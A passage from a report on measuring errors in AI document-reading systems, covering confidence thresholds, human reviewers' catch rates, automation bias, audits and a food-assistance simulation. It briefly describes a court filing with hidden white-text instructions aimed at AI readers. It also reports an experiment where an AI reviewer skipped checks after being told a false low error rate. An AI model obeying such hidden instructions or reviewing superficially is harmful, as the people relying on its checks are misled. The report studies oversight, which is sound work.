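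The share of fields counted as right depends heavily on the counting rules. Two studies, one by Kumar and one by Jin and colleagues, used the same invoice collection, but one found 73% of fields right and the other 52% to 54%. They used different models and different sets of fields. The gap is even larger for the receipts, where Kumar found 88.6% right and Gurram 49.0%. The choice of model probably doesn't explain this gap, because Gurram used the newer one. Correcting the 21% of error labels that were mistaken would raise Gurram's figure only to about 60%. Most of the gap probably comes from which fields each study counted and how closely a value had to match.

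An office should therefore ask a supplier how many fields were right before selection and who decided what counted as right. Gurram's test on 175 scanned forms, where 67.6% of fields were right, is probably the closest of these tests to office paperwork. The averaging method accepted 49.1% of the fields at a risk of 9.3%, and a guarantee that treated fields as independent allowed 28.0%.

### When the forms or the model change

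All these methods assume that new documents resemble the labelled ones. In *VERDICT* (2026), Harikrishnan, Vignesh and colleagues at the company Quantiphi tested what happens when the documents differ. They trained a scoring model on two collections of business documents and applied it to two kinds of form it had never seen. They used Gemini 3 Flash to extract the values throughout and kept the threshold at 0.90.

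| Documents | Right before selection | Coverage | Right among accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar business documents | 60.0% | 45% | 94.5% |
| Notices of large shareholdings | 77.2% | 34% | 81.9% |
| Registrations of foreign agents | 86.4% | 16% | 97.7% |

On the shareholding notices, the error rate among accepted values was more than three times as high as on familiar documents, although Gemini had read the notices more accurately. Reviewers would have had to read 66% of the fields to see about 73% of the errors, which is hardly better than picking fields at random. Raising the threshold from 0.80 to 0.90 lowered the accuracy from 83.5% to 81.9%. On the registrations, the accepted values were reliable, but reviewers would have had to read 84% of the fields.

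Jin and colleagues expect new forms to cause less trouble in their system because a page that resembles few earlier ones gets a lower score and goes to a reviewer. An office could get much of that protection from a simple rule that sends every new type of form to reviewers until the office has labelled enough examples.

Changing the model has a similar effect. When Harikrishnan and colleagues replaced Gemini 3 Flash with the less accurate Claude Haiku 4.5, accuracy among accepted values fell from 94.5% to 90.4% on familiar documents and from 81.9% to 72.5% on the shareholding notices. An office might not notice such a drop if its supplier updates the model while the forms and the threshold stay the same.

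Retraining a confidence score on newly labelled fields can improve it, but a small number of labels may not be enough. Harikrishnan and colleagues retrained their score on about 120 fields from each new kind of form. Its AUROC for distinguishing correct from incorrect values rose from 0.61 to 0.80 on the shareholding notices but fell from 0.84 to 0.75 on the registrations, where even 358 labelled fields did not bring it back to 0.84. Their more prominent result, an increase from 0.64 to 0.91, concerns whether the system had found the right place on the page, not whether the value was correct.

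Gurram's results suggest that offices can reuse the procedure but need to set a new threshold for each model. When Claude Haiku 4.5 and Qwen2.5-14B processed the receipts, and the method set each model's threshold from its own labelled output, the average selective risk stayed under 10%. Coverage was only 16.7% and 14.9%, about half of Sonnet 5's. The two models' stated confidence was less informative, with AUROCs of 0.61 and 0.68, compared with 0.85 for Sonnet 5.

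### From 1,500 errors to 300 unseen

In the running example, only 0.75% of the fields are wrong after the automated checks, so the office could accept all of them and still meet an error target of 5% or 10%. It needs a much lower target, such as 0.2%, and much more labelled data. For that target, the add-one rule would require at least 499 accepted fields without an error. A guarantee at 90% confidence would require about 1,150, or about 2,300 with a design effect of 2.

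Suppose the office accepts 80% of its fields and that r, the share of the remaining errors that it sends to reviewers, is also 0.8. Then

1,500 × 0.8 = 1,200

errors go to a reviewer and 300 pass unseen. The two values of 80% are independent assumptions, linked by

r = 1 − (coverage × selective risk) / error rate before selection.

The 300 errors are among 160,000 accepted fields, so the selective risk is about 0.19%. Reviewers receive the other 40,000 fields, which would take about 167 hours to check at 15 seconds each. About 3% of those fields are wrong.

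No study has measured r for forms on which 99% of fields are right, but it can be estimated by assuming that the scores of right and wrong fields follow bell curves of the same width. Under that assumption, catching 80% of the errors by reviewing 20% of the fields would take an AUROC of about 0.89, which the combined scores reached on familiar documents. With an AUROC of 0.70, typical of stated confidence alone, the same amount of review would catch only about 46% of the errors and miss about 810. The true share caught could be lower, because the automated checks have already removed many of the obvious errors.

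Reviewing a dose with a 1% chance of being wrong may matter more than reviewing a telephone number with a 10% chance. Lonkar proposes choosing fields for review by expected loss, taking into account the cost of review, how many fields staff can handle, and how often reviewers find the errors in the fields they check.

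## What human reviewers catch and miss

Reviewers in the running example receive 40,000 fields, of which 1,200 are wrong. They can err by accepting a misread value or changing a correct one. *From Process to Evidence* (Williams, 2026), a study of court rules on AI, measures review by how often people accept correct output and how often they catch incorrect output. The second rate is the catch rate, c in the formula for remaining errors. New York's court rules rely on careful human review, but Williams found no evidence in them of how well it works.

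### Why people accept wrong values

Automation bias is the tendency to accept an automated output and discount evidence against it. A reviewer who sees "Insulin, 10 units" beside a scan in which the second digit could be a 6 may assume that the software read the digit more accurately. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms, each shown with a suggested rating that supposedly came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, to build trust, and 12 of the other 40 were wrong.

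| Radiologists' experience | Rated correctly with a correct suggestion | Rated correctly with a wrong suggestion |
|---|---|---|
| Little | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderate | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Extensive | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Experience helped, but even the most experienced radiologists read fewer than half of the cases correctly when the suggestion was wrong. The comparison included no readings made without suggestions, so the difference in accuracy between cases with correct and wrong suggestions may partly reflect help from the correct ones.

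Anchoring can lead reviewers to accept a wrong entry even when they don't trust the software. If a field already contains a 0, the reviewer tends to check whether the digit on the form could be a 0 instead of reading it afresh, and a blurred 6 often could be. Survey researchers know this problem from dependent verification, in which a second person checks a code that the first has already entered. *Bias in the Loop* (Beck, Eckman and colleagues, 2025) applies the idea to AI and cites evidence that people who correct pre-filled answers make more systematic errors than people who start from nothing. Two reviewers who accept the same pre-filled value therefore provide less assurance than two who each read the form without seeing an earlier answer.

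Rare errors are also easier to miss. In 2005 Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues asked volunteers to look for tools in cluttered images, a simplified version of baggage screening. The volunteers missed about 7% of the tools when half the images contained one and about 30% when only 1% did. These percentages do not apply to reviewing fields, because checking one field is a different task from searching a picture. But errors are also rare in the running example, where only 3% of the fields in the review queue are wrong, so a reviewer will often confirm dozens of correct values in a row.

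Time pressure makes this worse, because accepting a value takes one click, while checking it means finding the right line on the right page. Beck and colleagues cite an experiment in which people anchored more strongly on an AI's answer when they had less time.

Loss of skill takes longer to appear. Budzyń and colleagues (2025) studied doctors in Poland who had begun using AI to find growths during colonoscopies. In colonoscopies done without the AI, the doctors found a precancerous growth about 28% of the time before it was introduced and 22% afterwards. The study was observational, so other changes may explain some of the fall. Office staff who have checked extracted values for years and seldom read a whole file could lose skill in the same way.

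### An experiment with 2,784 reviewers

In a task close to office work, Beck and colleagues paid 2,784 US online workers to check greenhouse gas emissions figures against tables from company reports. For each table, workers saw a value "according to the AI" and judged whether it was correct. The researchers had in fact chosen the values themselves, copying the kinds of mistake that language models had made on the same tables. Each person checked ten tables, but the results count only the last seven, four of which came with a wrong value.

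| Error in the value | Equivalent in Mr Adler's file | Share caught |
|---|---|---|
| Confused digits | 10 units instead of 16 | 82% |
| Right figure from the wrong year or category | The dose from last year's letter | About 77% |
| Figure that the written instructions excluded | A temporary hospital dose entered as his regular one | 31% |

Wrong years and wrong categories were separate kinds of error, so the average over all four kinds is about 67%. Conditions were favourable because the source was on the same screen, the print was clear, and more than half the values were wrong. People still missed nearly a fifth of the confused digits. They also spent about as long on wrong values (54 seconds) as on correct ones (55 seconds), so they apparently did not pause over most wrong values.

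The 31% shows the limits of checking by people who can read the source but don't fully understand the rules. In one table, the value was correct, but recognising this required knowing two ways of accounting for purchased electricity, and only 21% of people accepted it.

The researchers also varied three conditions at random. Showing people three wrong values at the start, which might have put them on their guard, made no difference to their later performance. A bonus for the most accurate tenth also made no difference. When people had to type in the right value after each rejection, they rejected fewer values, missing more errors but also wrongly rejecting fewer correct values. This requirement changed overall accuracy by at most about two percentage points.

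People who were sceptical of AI caught more errors than those who liked it, but they also rejected more correct values. This evidence is weaker than the rest because fewer than half the participants had answered the survey on attitudes, and the researchers could not assign attitudes at random.

Every participant saw a suggested value, so the experiment measures how often people caught errors but doesn't isolate automation bias. Some participants would probably have misread the tables even without a suggestion.

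### Doctors checking draft replies

Catch rates were much lower when Biro and colleagues (2025) tested doctors on AI-drafted replies to patients. PcMED Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses* summarises the study, in which 20 primary care doctors each handled 18 messages in a simulation. Four of the drafts contained factual errors or harmful omissions, and the doctors missed 66.6% of these on average. According to epocrates, between 13 and 15 of the 20 doctors failed to deal adequately with each error. Only one doctor dealt with all four.

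Afterwards, 90% of the doctors agreed that the drafts were trustworthy and 75% that they were safe to use. Fox and colleagues cite this study as evidence that doctors catch omissions about as often as other errors. With 20 doctors and four errors, the true catch rate could easily be ten percentage points higher or lower. Still, the gap between one-third here and two-thirds in the emissions experiment is too large to attribute to chance alone. A likely reason is that the online workers had one value to check on each screen, while the doctors had to work out which statements in a paragraph needed checking.

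Human review can work well. *For the record*, a review of speech technology in clinical notes, reports that human checking reduced clinically significant errors in dictated notes from 63.6% to 7.8%. It also warns that omissions may be particularly hard to identify. Speech recognition often inserts a word that sounds right but makes no sense in the sentence, so the reader has a reason to stop. A clinician may also remember the consultation. An official checking Mr Adler's dose has no such cue and was not at the consultation.

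Planting errors in documents is a better test of reviewers than asking staff what errors they found, because staff can report only the errors they noticed. In *Ambient AI in primary care*, a survey of British family doctors, for example, 44% of those using AI to write notes said they found errors in 10% to 30% of the documents.

### When reviewers know more than the software

Some studies find weak automation bias or none. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (Ziadeh and Knoche, 2025) found contradictory results even among studies of professionals using similar kinds of assistance. It reports that people with more knowledge of a field depend less on an AI's explanations, because they can often decide from the raw data. For example, a doctor who sees a patient's blood results may not need to know why the software recommends a drug.

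This suggests that much depends on whether the reviewer has a better source of information than the software. *Confirmation bias* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2025) cites a review of 106 experiments that is consistent with this. People working with AI did better than either alone when the people were stronger than the AI, but usually did worse than the AI alone when the AI was stronger.

Recchia and colleagues tested the less favourable situation by giving 192 online participants difficult two-choice questions on subjects they were unlikely to know. Participants could discuss the questions with GPT-4, which was right on 75% of them. They knew only that the model was correct "most of the time, but not all of the time". Half of the participants first read the model's arguments for both answers, which helped when the model was wrong but gave no overall advantage.

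In the second study, participants read long answers from GPT-4 and then researched them online. They became more confident in the answers, including the wrong ones. Confirmation bias, the tendency to favour evidence for what one already believes, is a likely explanation.

Earlier experiments on overseeing AI had more encouraging results. Recchia and colleagues reanalysed data from one of them and concluded that people had probably done well partly because they knew things the model did not, an advantage that shrinks as models improve. With a misread dose, however, an official who can see the original form can notice the 16 without medical knowledge. Deciding whether a summary has left out something medically important is much more like the questions in the experiment.

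### Reviewers told the wrong error rate

What reviewers believe about the error rate should affect how much they check. In the October paper *Counting the Bandages*, independent researcher Lijo (2026) tested this with AI reviewers, not people. Claude Sonnet 5.5 reviewed short business briefs drafted by another AI, each with nine figures taken from the official filings of three companies. It could look up one figure at a time, and was told that each look-up would take 3 minutes and each missed error would waste 10 hours.

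In the main comparison, 12 of 40 briefs contained a wrong figure, a rate of 30%.

| What the reviewer learned about the error rate | Reviews with no look-up | Briefs that went out wrong |
|---|---|---|
| 30%, the truth | 0 of 40 | 0 |
| 3% | 29 of 40 | 9 (22.5%) |
| 3%, with a warning to treat the figure as unverified | At least 26 of 40 | 7 (17.5%) |

The model missed errors only in reviews where it never looked at a line exposing the mistake. In the 20 reviews where it did look at such a line, it corrected the mistake every time. The warning had little effect. In 26 reviews, the model called the 3% figure unverified but then checked nothing.

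The model's behaviour was reasonable given its instructions. Checking all nine figures took 27 minutes, so a full check was worthwhile only if the chance of an error was above 27/600, or 4.5%. The model was working from an error rate of 3%, which was below that threshold. The damage occurred because that rate was false.

An office could unintentionally mislead reviewers by giving them the supplier's overall accuracy figure instead of the error rate in their own queue. If the supplier says that 99% of fields are correct, a reviewer may expect one error in 100. But the confidence threshold has concentrated errors in the review queue, where the true rate is three in 100.

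Lijo's paper has no new data on people, but it describes an experiment in which Dell'Acqua and colleagues gave consultants a business task chosen because GPT-4 handled it badly. Consultants without AI were right 84.5% of the time and took 37.7 minutes on average. Those with GPT-4 were right 70.6% of the time and took 30.9 minutes. A third group, which had GPT-4 and an introduction to prompting, was right 60.0% of the time and took 26.2 minutes. Because the experiment included an unaided group, it is good evidence that AI can make people faster and less accurate. It cannot show that the consultants overestimated the AI, because the researchers did not ask them to estimate its error rate or vary the error rate they were told.

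There is also a reason for a fully attentive reviewer to catch a smaller share of errors as the software improves. In Lijo's mathematical model, a share q of drafts contain an error, finding one takes κ minutes on average, repairing it takes R minutes, and missing it costs D minutes. The reviewer who minimises total time checks each draft for

κ × ln(q / q₀) minutes, where q₀ = κ / (D − R),

and catches a share 1 − q₀/q of the errors. If q is below q₀, checking does not pay.

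With κ = 5, R = 10 and D = 600, q₀ is 0.85%. If 10% of drafts are wrong, the best checking time is about 12 minutes, which catches 92% of the errors. If a better model reduces the share of wrong drafts to 1%, the best checking time is under a minute, which catches about 15%. In both cases, 0.85% of drafts are still wrong after checking, so the better model saves time but doesn't reduce the number of errors that go out.

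The formula assumes that each draft has at most one error and that detection depends on time in a particular way. The AI reviewer did not follow the formula closely, because it nearly always checked either everything or nothing. The calculation still gives an office reason to measure c again after installing a more accurate system.

### Showing the source and hiding the answer

Offices can change the review task to address these causes, though the evidence for most of the changes is indirect. The simplest change is to show the relevant part of the scan beside each value. In Lijo's test, the AI reviewer's failures all came from not looking at the source, and a screen that already displays it removes that possibility. Participants in Beck and colleagues' study had such a screen and caught around four-fifths of copying errors, but under a third of errors that required the instructions to detect.

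The image shown to the reviewer should include enough of the page to identify the document. If the software took "10 units" from last year's letter, a close crop of those words would appear to confirm the wrong dose, but a crop that included the letter's date might reveal the error. The reviewer also needs to see everything the software can read. Hopkins's *If your AI risk register says ‘human review', send it back* describes a Connecticut case in which a litigant hid instructions to AI systems in a filing, using white text on a white background. The court was not using AI on the filing, but a person checking the visible page would have missed the text.

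Reading the source before the output should reduce anchoring, though none of the experiments above tested this order. The practice should be most useful for finding omissions in summaries. An official could read the letter about Mr Adler, write down the facts that affect his care, and only then open the summary. Someone who had noted the daughter's departure would see at once that the summary left it out. This takes a minute or two for a five-line letter, but for a 50-page asylum interview it would use up most of the time the summary saves, so an office might reserve it for certain cases.

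Blind re-entry applies the same principle to single fields. A clerk types the value from the scan without seeing the model's answer, and software compares the two. Suppose the office does this for the insulin dose and the allergies on every form. At 15 seconds each, those 20,000 fields would take about 83 hours. With the running example's average error rate after automated checks, 0.75%, about 150 of them are wrong. Even if ambiguous handwriting leads the clerk to repeat the model's mistake on a fifth of those, the comparison exposes the other 120. Ordinary review would find 72, if four-fifths of the errors go to a reviewer who catches 60% of them. No experiment described here confirms these figures, and clerks' own slips would create extra disagreements to resolve.

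### Seeded errors, workload and the power to reject

The office can measure the catch rate, c, by planting known errors in the queue, called seeded errors. If reviewers catch 60 of 100, the catch rate for errors of that kind is probably between 50% and 70%. The seeded errors have to resemble real ones, such as a believable dose from the wrong letter, because reviewers catch absurd values more easily. Lijo cites evidence that seeded errors can make detection look better than it is. The office also needs to keep the true values separately and restore them before anyone acts on the file.

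Seeding might also help reviewers pay attention by making errors more common. Adding 1,000 planted errors to the 40,000 fields would raise the share of wrong values from 3% to about 5.4%. The effect of such a small increase is uncertain, and in the emissions experiment people missed many errors even when most of the values they saw were wrong.

The emissions experiment gives some support for limiting reviewers' workload. After adjustment for other differences, people who spent longer on the whole task missed fewer errors, though they also rejected more correct values. They chose their own pace, so careful people may have worked more slowly. No result here supports a particular daily maximum, but an office could find one by comparing the share of seeded errors that reviewers catch at the start and end of a shift.

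Reviewers also need the power to reject an output, which EU law will require for some systems, and rejecting it has to be easy. The finding that people reject fewer values when they must supply a correction suggests letting reviewers send a doubtful field, with one click, to somebody else who enters the value from the source. This will produce more unnecessary rejections, but for an insulin dose, an unnecessary rejection is usually better than a missed error. A manager who counts only fields completed per hour would discourage reviewers from using this option.

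### The Florida filing

A reviewer's corrections are lost if the uncorrected version is filed. In *JMOR Properties, LLC v. Artist Alley Townhomes, LLC* (2026), a case in Florida's Fourth District Court of Appeal, a lawyer filed a petition full of false citations and arguments. He said that AI software had written the first draft and that he had checked every citation and removed the false ones, but that he then worked from the wrong version while making final edits and filed the AI's draft. The court treated this account as an allegation and referred him to the state bar, which can discipline lawyers.

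If the account is true, he caught the false citations, but his review had no effect. Much the same happened with the London patient's summary. For this reason, c should include only corrections that reach the final record. If the office in the running example caught 720 errors but lost 2% of the corrections, about 14 errors would end up in the final record.

Hopkins recommends tying each approval to a specific version. The software can compute a hash when the reviewer approves a file and block the release of any version whose hash differs. Document readers add another risk because an office may process a file again when a new letter arrives. If the model still reads the dose as 10, it could overwrite the reviewer's 16. Corrected fields need a lock, or at least a warning before software changes them.

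The petition would have failed even if the right version had been filed. The court noted that the revised draft also left out the law that decided the matter, which had been settled since at least 1979. Checking the draft's citations could not have revealed this omission.

### Review time and time saved

Reviewing an AI document reader's output can use up much of the time the tool saves. Hopkins gives the hypothetical example of a tool that saves ten minutes of drafting but adds fifteen minutes of checking. Research on AI-drafted replies to patients, which a reviewer edits before sending, shows that the concern is realistic.

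*A scoping review of studies on secure messaging through patient portals* covers 35 studies of AI-drafted replies to patients. In live trials, clinicians used few of the drafts, nearly always had to edit those they used, and did not consistently save time, although many felt less burdened. TechTarget's *AI-drafted patient portal messages save 7% on response times* reports a New York University study in which drafts saved about 20 seconds per reply. By contrast, Dartmouth's *AI Mistakes Can Cost Doctors Time When Writing to Patients* (2026) describes an analysis of 146,000 conversations and concludes that editing a draft may take doctors longer than writing the reply themselves.

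AI can save more time on longer tasks, but review time still limits the savings. In OpenAI's GDPval, a test based on professional work, experts take an average of 404 minutes to do a task and 109 minutes to review a finished one. Lijo calculates that if experts review every output, the process can be at most about 3.7 times as fast as an expert working without AI, however quickly the AI works.

Lijo also proposes a way to compare time with errors: divide the minutes saved by the number of extra errors. The result is the break-even cost of an error. Suppose that typing a field from the page takes a clerk 15 seconds, the same as checking one. Entering all 200,000 fields by hand would take about 833 hours, compared with 167 hours to review 40,000, so the document reader saves about 667 hours, or 40,000 minutes. If it leaves 780 errors and the clerks would have left 400, the break-even cost is

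40,000 / (780 − 400) = about 105 minutes per error.

The office saves time overall if correcting a remaining error takes less than 105 minutes of work on average. That may be true of telephone numbers, but correction time doesn't measure the harm of an insulin overdose, which is a reason to treat critical fields separately.

The saving also depends heavily on reviewing each field in 15 seconds. People in the emissions experiment averaged 48 seconds per table after some practice. At that pace, reviewing 40,000 fields would take 533 hours. Typing the values would also take longer if most of that time is spent finding them.

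### From 1,200 errors to 480

For the running example, suppose that reviewers catch 60% of the errors they receive, so c = 0.6. This is an illustrative figure, somewhat below the average in the emissions experiment and well above the doctors' result. Reviewers then catch

1,200 × 0.6 = 720

errors and miss 480. Together with the 300 errors that the confidence threshold let through, 780 wrong fields remain out of 200,000, or 0.39%.

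If reviewers caught about one-third of the errors in the fields they see, as the doctors did, roughly 1,100 errors would remain. If they caught 82%, as people did with confused digits, about 516 would remain. Even perfect reviewers would miss 300 errors, because those are in fields they never see.

These totals assume that reviewers do not change correct values to wrong ones. Reviewers also receive 38,800 correct fields, and if they wrongly changed 1% of them, they would introduce 388 new errors, more than half as many as they had removed.

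## Audit samples and outside audits

The 780 wrong fields in the running example are in records the office regards as finished. A real office would not know this number, because the calculation assumes how many errors each check catches. To estimate how many errors remain, it has to compare a sample of finished records with the original documents.

### Why complaints and appeals undercount errors

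Many offices learn about their errors mainly from complaints and appeals. A complaint requires somebody to see the wrong value, recognise it as wrong and report it. Mr Adler might query a letter that gives his dose as 10 units, but he would not complain about a summary that omits his scan, because he never sees the summary, and the official who reads it does not know the scan is missing. The number of errors found through appeals also depends on how many people choose to appeal, which is one reason the veterans' claims figures are hard to interpret.

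US hospital data give a rough measure of how much voluntary reporting misses. HHS Office of Inspector General's *Hospitals Did Not Capture Half of Patient Harm Events* covers whether hospitals had recorded injuries that government inspectors had already identified independently. According to Advisory Board's *Hospitals overlook almost half of patient harm events* (2025), the inspectors had looked at 770 patients discharged in October 2018 and found that 299 had suffered harm. They later asked hospitals about 266 of the harm events. The hospitals had no record of 49% in their reporting systems, and for another 16% it was unclear whether they had one.

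The HHS Office of Inspector General's *Hospitals Reported Few Captured Patient Harm Events to CMS and States* covers 94 patient harm events that hospitals had recorded. The hospitals were required to report 15 of these to federal or state authorities and reported 5.

Staff were more likely to notice an injured patient than an office is to notice a believable wrong dose in a database, so complaints probably miss an even larger share of silent errors. In drug safety, *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* cites regulatory guidance against using voluntary reports to estimate how common a side effect is. Complaints are still a good way to discover kinds of error that nobody had thought to look for.

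### Checking a random sample against the source

For an audit sample, the office picks fields at random from everything it has released, including those the software accepted without review. A clerk then re-enters them from the source without seeing the output, as in the blind re-entry described earlier. Where the two values differ, a second person checks the scan, since the clerk may have made the mistake. A clerk who mistypes 1% of 1,000 fields adds ten false discrepancies.

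With 780 wrong fields in 200,000, the error rate is 0.39%, so a sample of 1,000 fields would contain about four errors. Checking the sample would take the clerk about four hours at 15 seconds per field. But four errors in 1,000 give a 95% confidence interval of roughly 0.1% to 1.0%, or about 200 to 2,000 wrong fields in the full set. To estimate the number of wrong fields to within 25%, the office would have to check about 16,000 fields, which would take about 66 hours.

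The office also needs a baseline for comparison, and Lijo recommends applying the same blind audit to work done without AI. The previous section used an assumed 400 errors, a rate of 0.2%, for clerks typing everything by hand. To distinguish 0.2% from 0.39% with reasonable reliability, the office would need to audit about 13,000 fields from each method.

Summaries need a different procedure, because the office can't sample omissions the way it samples fields. The auditor would pick whole summaries at random and list the important facts from each file before opening its summary, as in the review method described earlier. This takes much longer per case, so the samples will be smaller and the estimates rougher.

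An audit against the source cannot find errors in the source. If the doctor had written 61 units by mistake, the clerk would type 61 and the audit would count the field as correct. The Supplemental Nutrition Assistance Program (SNAP), which helps low-income households in the United States buy food, has a more thorough audit. According to *Reducing SNAP Payment Errors at Lower Cost With AI* (Chohlas-Wood, 2026), each state draws a random sample of households every month. Its auditors re-examine the files, interview the recipients again and collect new information. They can therefore discover a job that the household never declared, which comparing documents would not reveal.

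### When the sample contains no errors

If a fraction p of the fields is wrong, the chance that n independent checks find no errors is

(1 − p)^n.

If n independent checks find no errors, the true error rate is below about 3/n with 95% confidence. This is called the rule of three. At a small error rate p, the chance of finding no errors in n checks is about e^(−np). That chance falls to 5% when p is about 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3, and it is lower still at higher error rates. *Missing data as data* credits the rule to Hanley and Lippman-Hand, and *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* recommends it for samples of more than 30.

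If errors cluster on the same forms, the office has to divide the number of checks by the design effect, which measures that clustering.

| Checks without an error | Highest likely rate, independent errors | Highest likely rate, design effect of 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 3% | 6% |
| 1,000 | 0.3% | 0.6% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 0.2% |
| 6,000 | 0.05% | 0.1% |

To show an error rate below 0.1%, an office needs to check about 3,000 fields and find no errors, or about 6,000 if the design effect is 2. Checking one field on each of 3,000 forms instead of all 20 fields on 150 forms avoids most of the clustering, but staff have to open many more files.

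A sample of 1,000 fields with no errors doesn't rule out an error rate of 0.3%, which would mean 600 wrong fields in 200,000. Finding even one error greatly increases the number of checks needed. An office that finds one error in a sample of n fields can only conclude that the rate is below about 4.7/n, so it would need about 4,700 checks to show a rate under 0.1%.

Lijo uses the same reasoning to work out when a reviewer could safely stop checking drafts. In the earlier example, checking was not worthwhile if fewer than 0.85% of drafts were wrong. To establish with 95% confidence that the error rate was that low, somebody would first have to check 352 drafts of the same kind and find no errors.

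The rule assumes that the auditor finds every error in the sample. If the auditor would catch only 80% of errors, a clean sample of 1,000 puts the error rate below 0.375%, not 0.3%. For this reason, *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* advises asking how thoroughly researchers looked for harmful effects before accepting a report that there were none.

### Sampling more fields where errors do the most harm

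Suppose the office is most concerned about the insulin dose and the allergies, two of the 20 fields on each form. A simple random sample of 1,000 fields would include only about 100 entries from these two. Even if all 100 were right, the error rate across all 20,000 insulin and allergy entries could be as high as 3%, or 600 wrong entries.

A stratified sample divides the fields into groups and draws a set number from each. The office could check 600 of the critical fields and 400 of the others. Suppose it finds six errors among the critical fields and one among the rest:

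| Group | Fields in total | Checked | Errors found | Estimated rate | Estimated errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Doses and allergies | 20,000 | 600 | 6 | 1% | 200 |
| All other fields | 180,000 | 400 | 1 | 0.25% | 450 |

Weighting each group by its size gives 650 errors in 200,000 fields, or about 0.33%. Dividing the seven errors by the 1,000 checks would give 0.7%, which is too high because critical fields make up a much larger share of the sample than of the records.

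The drawback is a less precise overall estimate. In this sample, each error found in an ordinary field represents 450 errors in the records, so finding two instead of one would raise the estimated total from 650 to 1,100. An office that has to publish an overall rate may also need a larger sample of ordinary fields.

The same method works for groups that differ in error rate. In the running example, about 0.19% of the fields accepted without review are wrong, compared with 1.2% of those that reviewers have checked. Separate samples would show the office whether to change its confidence threshold or its review procedure. They could also cover languages or types of form that rarely appear in a simple sample.

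### Estimating what two reviewers both missed

An office can also estimate how many errors remain by having two people check the same records independently. Pólya's *Probabilities in Proofreading* (1976) describes the method for misprints in a book. Cut the Knot's *Proofreading Example* traces the formula to a 1949 paper by Deming and Chandra Sekhar and notes that demographers use it to estimate births and deaths.

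Suppose one reviewer finds 40 errors and the other finds 30, with 20 in common. The first reviewer found 20 of the second one's 30 errors, or two-thirds. If that reviewer also found two-thirds of all the errors, the 40 errors are two-thirds of the total, so there are 60 in all. In general, if the reviewers find a and b errors with c in common, the formulas given by Weisstein, in *Proofreading Mistakes*, are

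total = ab / c

missed by both = (a − c)(b − c) / c.

Together the two reviewers found 40 + 30 − 20 = 50 different errors, which leaves 10 that neither saw. Even if the assumptions hold, the true number of missed errors could easily be anywhere from zero to about 20. If the reviewers have no errors in common, the formula gives no answer.

The method assumes that every error is equally easy to find. *Confidence in Page Algorithm*, from Distributed Proofreaders, a volunteer project that proofreads digitised books, warns that the estimate is too low when some errors are harder to find than others. Suppose there are 100 errors, and each reviewer finds 80% of the 50 easy ones and 20% of the 50 hard ones. Each finds 50 errors, with about 34 in common. The formula estimates that neither reviewer found 7 or 8 of the errors, but the true number is about 34, nearly all of them hard.

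Errors that neither reviewer could have found, such as a digit changed in the scan itself, do not affect the calculation at all.

The estimate also becomes too low if both reviewers see the same output first, because they then tend to miss the same errors. If this raised the number of errors both found from 20 to 28, the estimated number missed by both would fall from 10 to less than one. The estimate can be too high when reviewers specialise, for example if one knows drug names and the other checks addresses, because they then find few of the same errors.

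### What seeded errors cannot measure

An office can make a similar estimate from seeded errors. If reviewers catch 60% of the seeded errors and correct 720 real ones, the office might conclude that 480 real errors are left in the queue.

That estimate is too low if the seeded errors are easier to find than the real ones. Suppose the office planted altered digits, but many of the real errors came from correctly reading an old letter. If reviewers catch only 40% of the real errors, the 720 they corrected came from 1,800, and 1,080 remain. The office could not detect this from the seeded errors, because it can plant only the kinds of error it already knows about.

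Seeding also measures only the step where the office plants the errors. If it plants them in the review queue, the result does not cover the 300 errors that the confidence threshold let through. A random sample of released records includes errors from every step, even kinds that nobody expected.

### Reviewing unflagged cases in food assistance

Chohlas-Wood's November 2026 simulation used SNAP's random audits to compare ways of choosing cases for review. SNAP's payment error rate is the sum of dollars overpaid and underpaid, divided by total benefits. From October 2027, states with a rate of 6% or more will have to pay part of the benefits. Some states therefore ask experienced staff to check cases before the first payment, but these staff cannot check every case.

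The simulation compared three ways of using that time. With risk-based review, a statistical model ranks cases by how likely they are to contain an error, and staff search the highest-ranked ones. With AI-based review, a language model reads every file and flags specific discrepancies, and staff check only those. With combined review, staff check all the flags, then search the highest-risk unflagged cases.

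Of the 49 jurisdictions in the simulation, 27 started at or above the 6% threshold. AI flags alone brought 19 of them below it, risk-based review 25, and combined review 26. In the 25 that both risk-based and combined review brought below 6%, risk-based review typically cost about seven times as much as combined review.

AI flags alone did worst because some errors cannot be detected from the file. The simulated AI could detect that a caseworker had copied a wage incorrectly from a pay slip, but not that the applicant had a second job. Checking flags quickly brought the rate below 6% in California, but in Massachusetts staff ran out of flags while the rate was still above 6%.

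The AI's accuracy in this simulation is an assumption, since Chohlas-Wood did not test a language model on real files. The model flags 80% of the errors it could detect, 80% of its flags are real errors, and reviewers correct 80% of the real errors they check. Checking every flag therefore corrects at most 64% (0.8 × 0.8) of the detectable errors. The table shows how many of the 27 jurisdictions got below 6% when one assumption changed.

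| Assumption | AI flags only | Combined review |
|---|---|---|
| Main version | 19 | 26 |
| AI can detect fewer kinds of error | 14 | 25 |
| AI can also detect unreported information | 27 | 27 |
| AI flags 60% of detectable errors | 17 | 25 |
| Reviewers correct 60% of flagged errors | 17 | 24 |

Reviewing some unflagged cases therefore protects a state against an AI that detects fewer errors than the state expected. It helps less when reviewers fail to correct flagged errors, because staff doing combined review never search a flagged case for other errors. In a variant where staff also searched the unflagged parts of flagged cases, all 27 jurisdictions got below 6%, usually at a higher cost. An official who has dealt with a flag on Mr Adler's dose should not assume the rest of his form is right.

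The roughly sevenfold cost difference is less certain than the benefit of looking at unflagged cases. The simulation allows five minutes to check a flag and ten minutes to check each unflagged category of information, such as wages. But in a case study that Chohlas-Wood cites, experienced staff checked both earned and unearned income in under five minutes, compared with 20 minutes at the simulated rate. Halving the time per category reduced the cost difference to 3.5 times. The costs also exclude building the AI system.

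The payment data probably make the target look too easy to reach. They omit households found ineligible, so most jurisdictions start with a lower error rate than their official one. The comparison between methods is more reliable than the estimated number of states that would avoid paying.

### Twenty medical note-taking tools in Ontario

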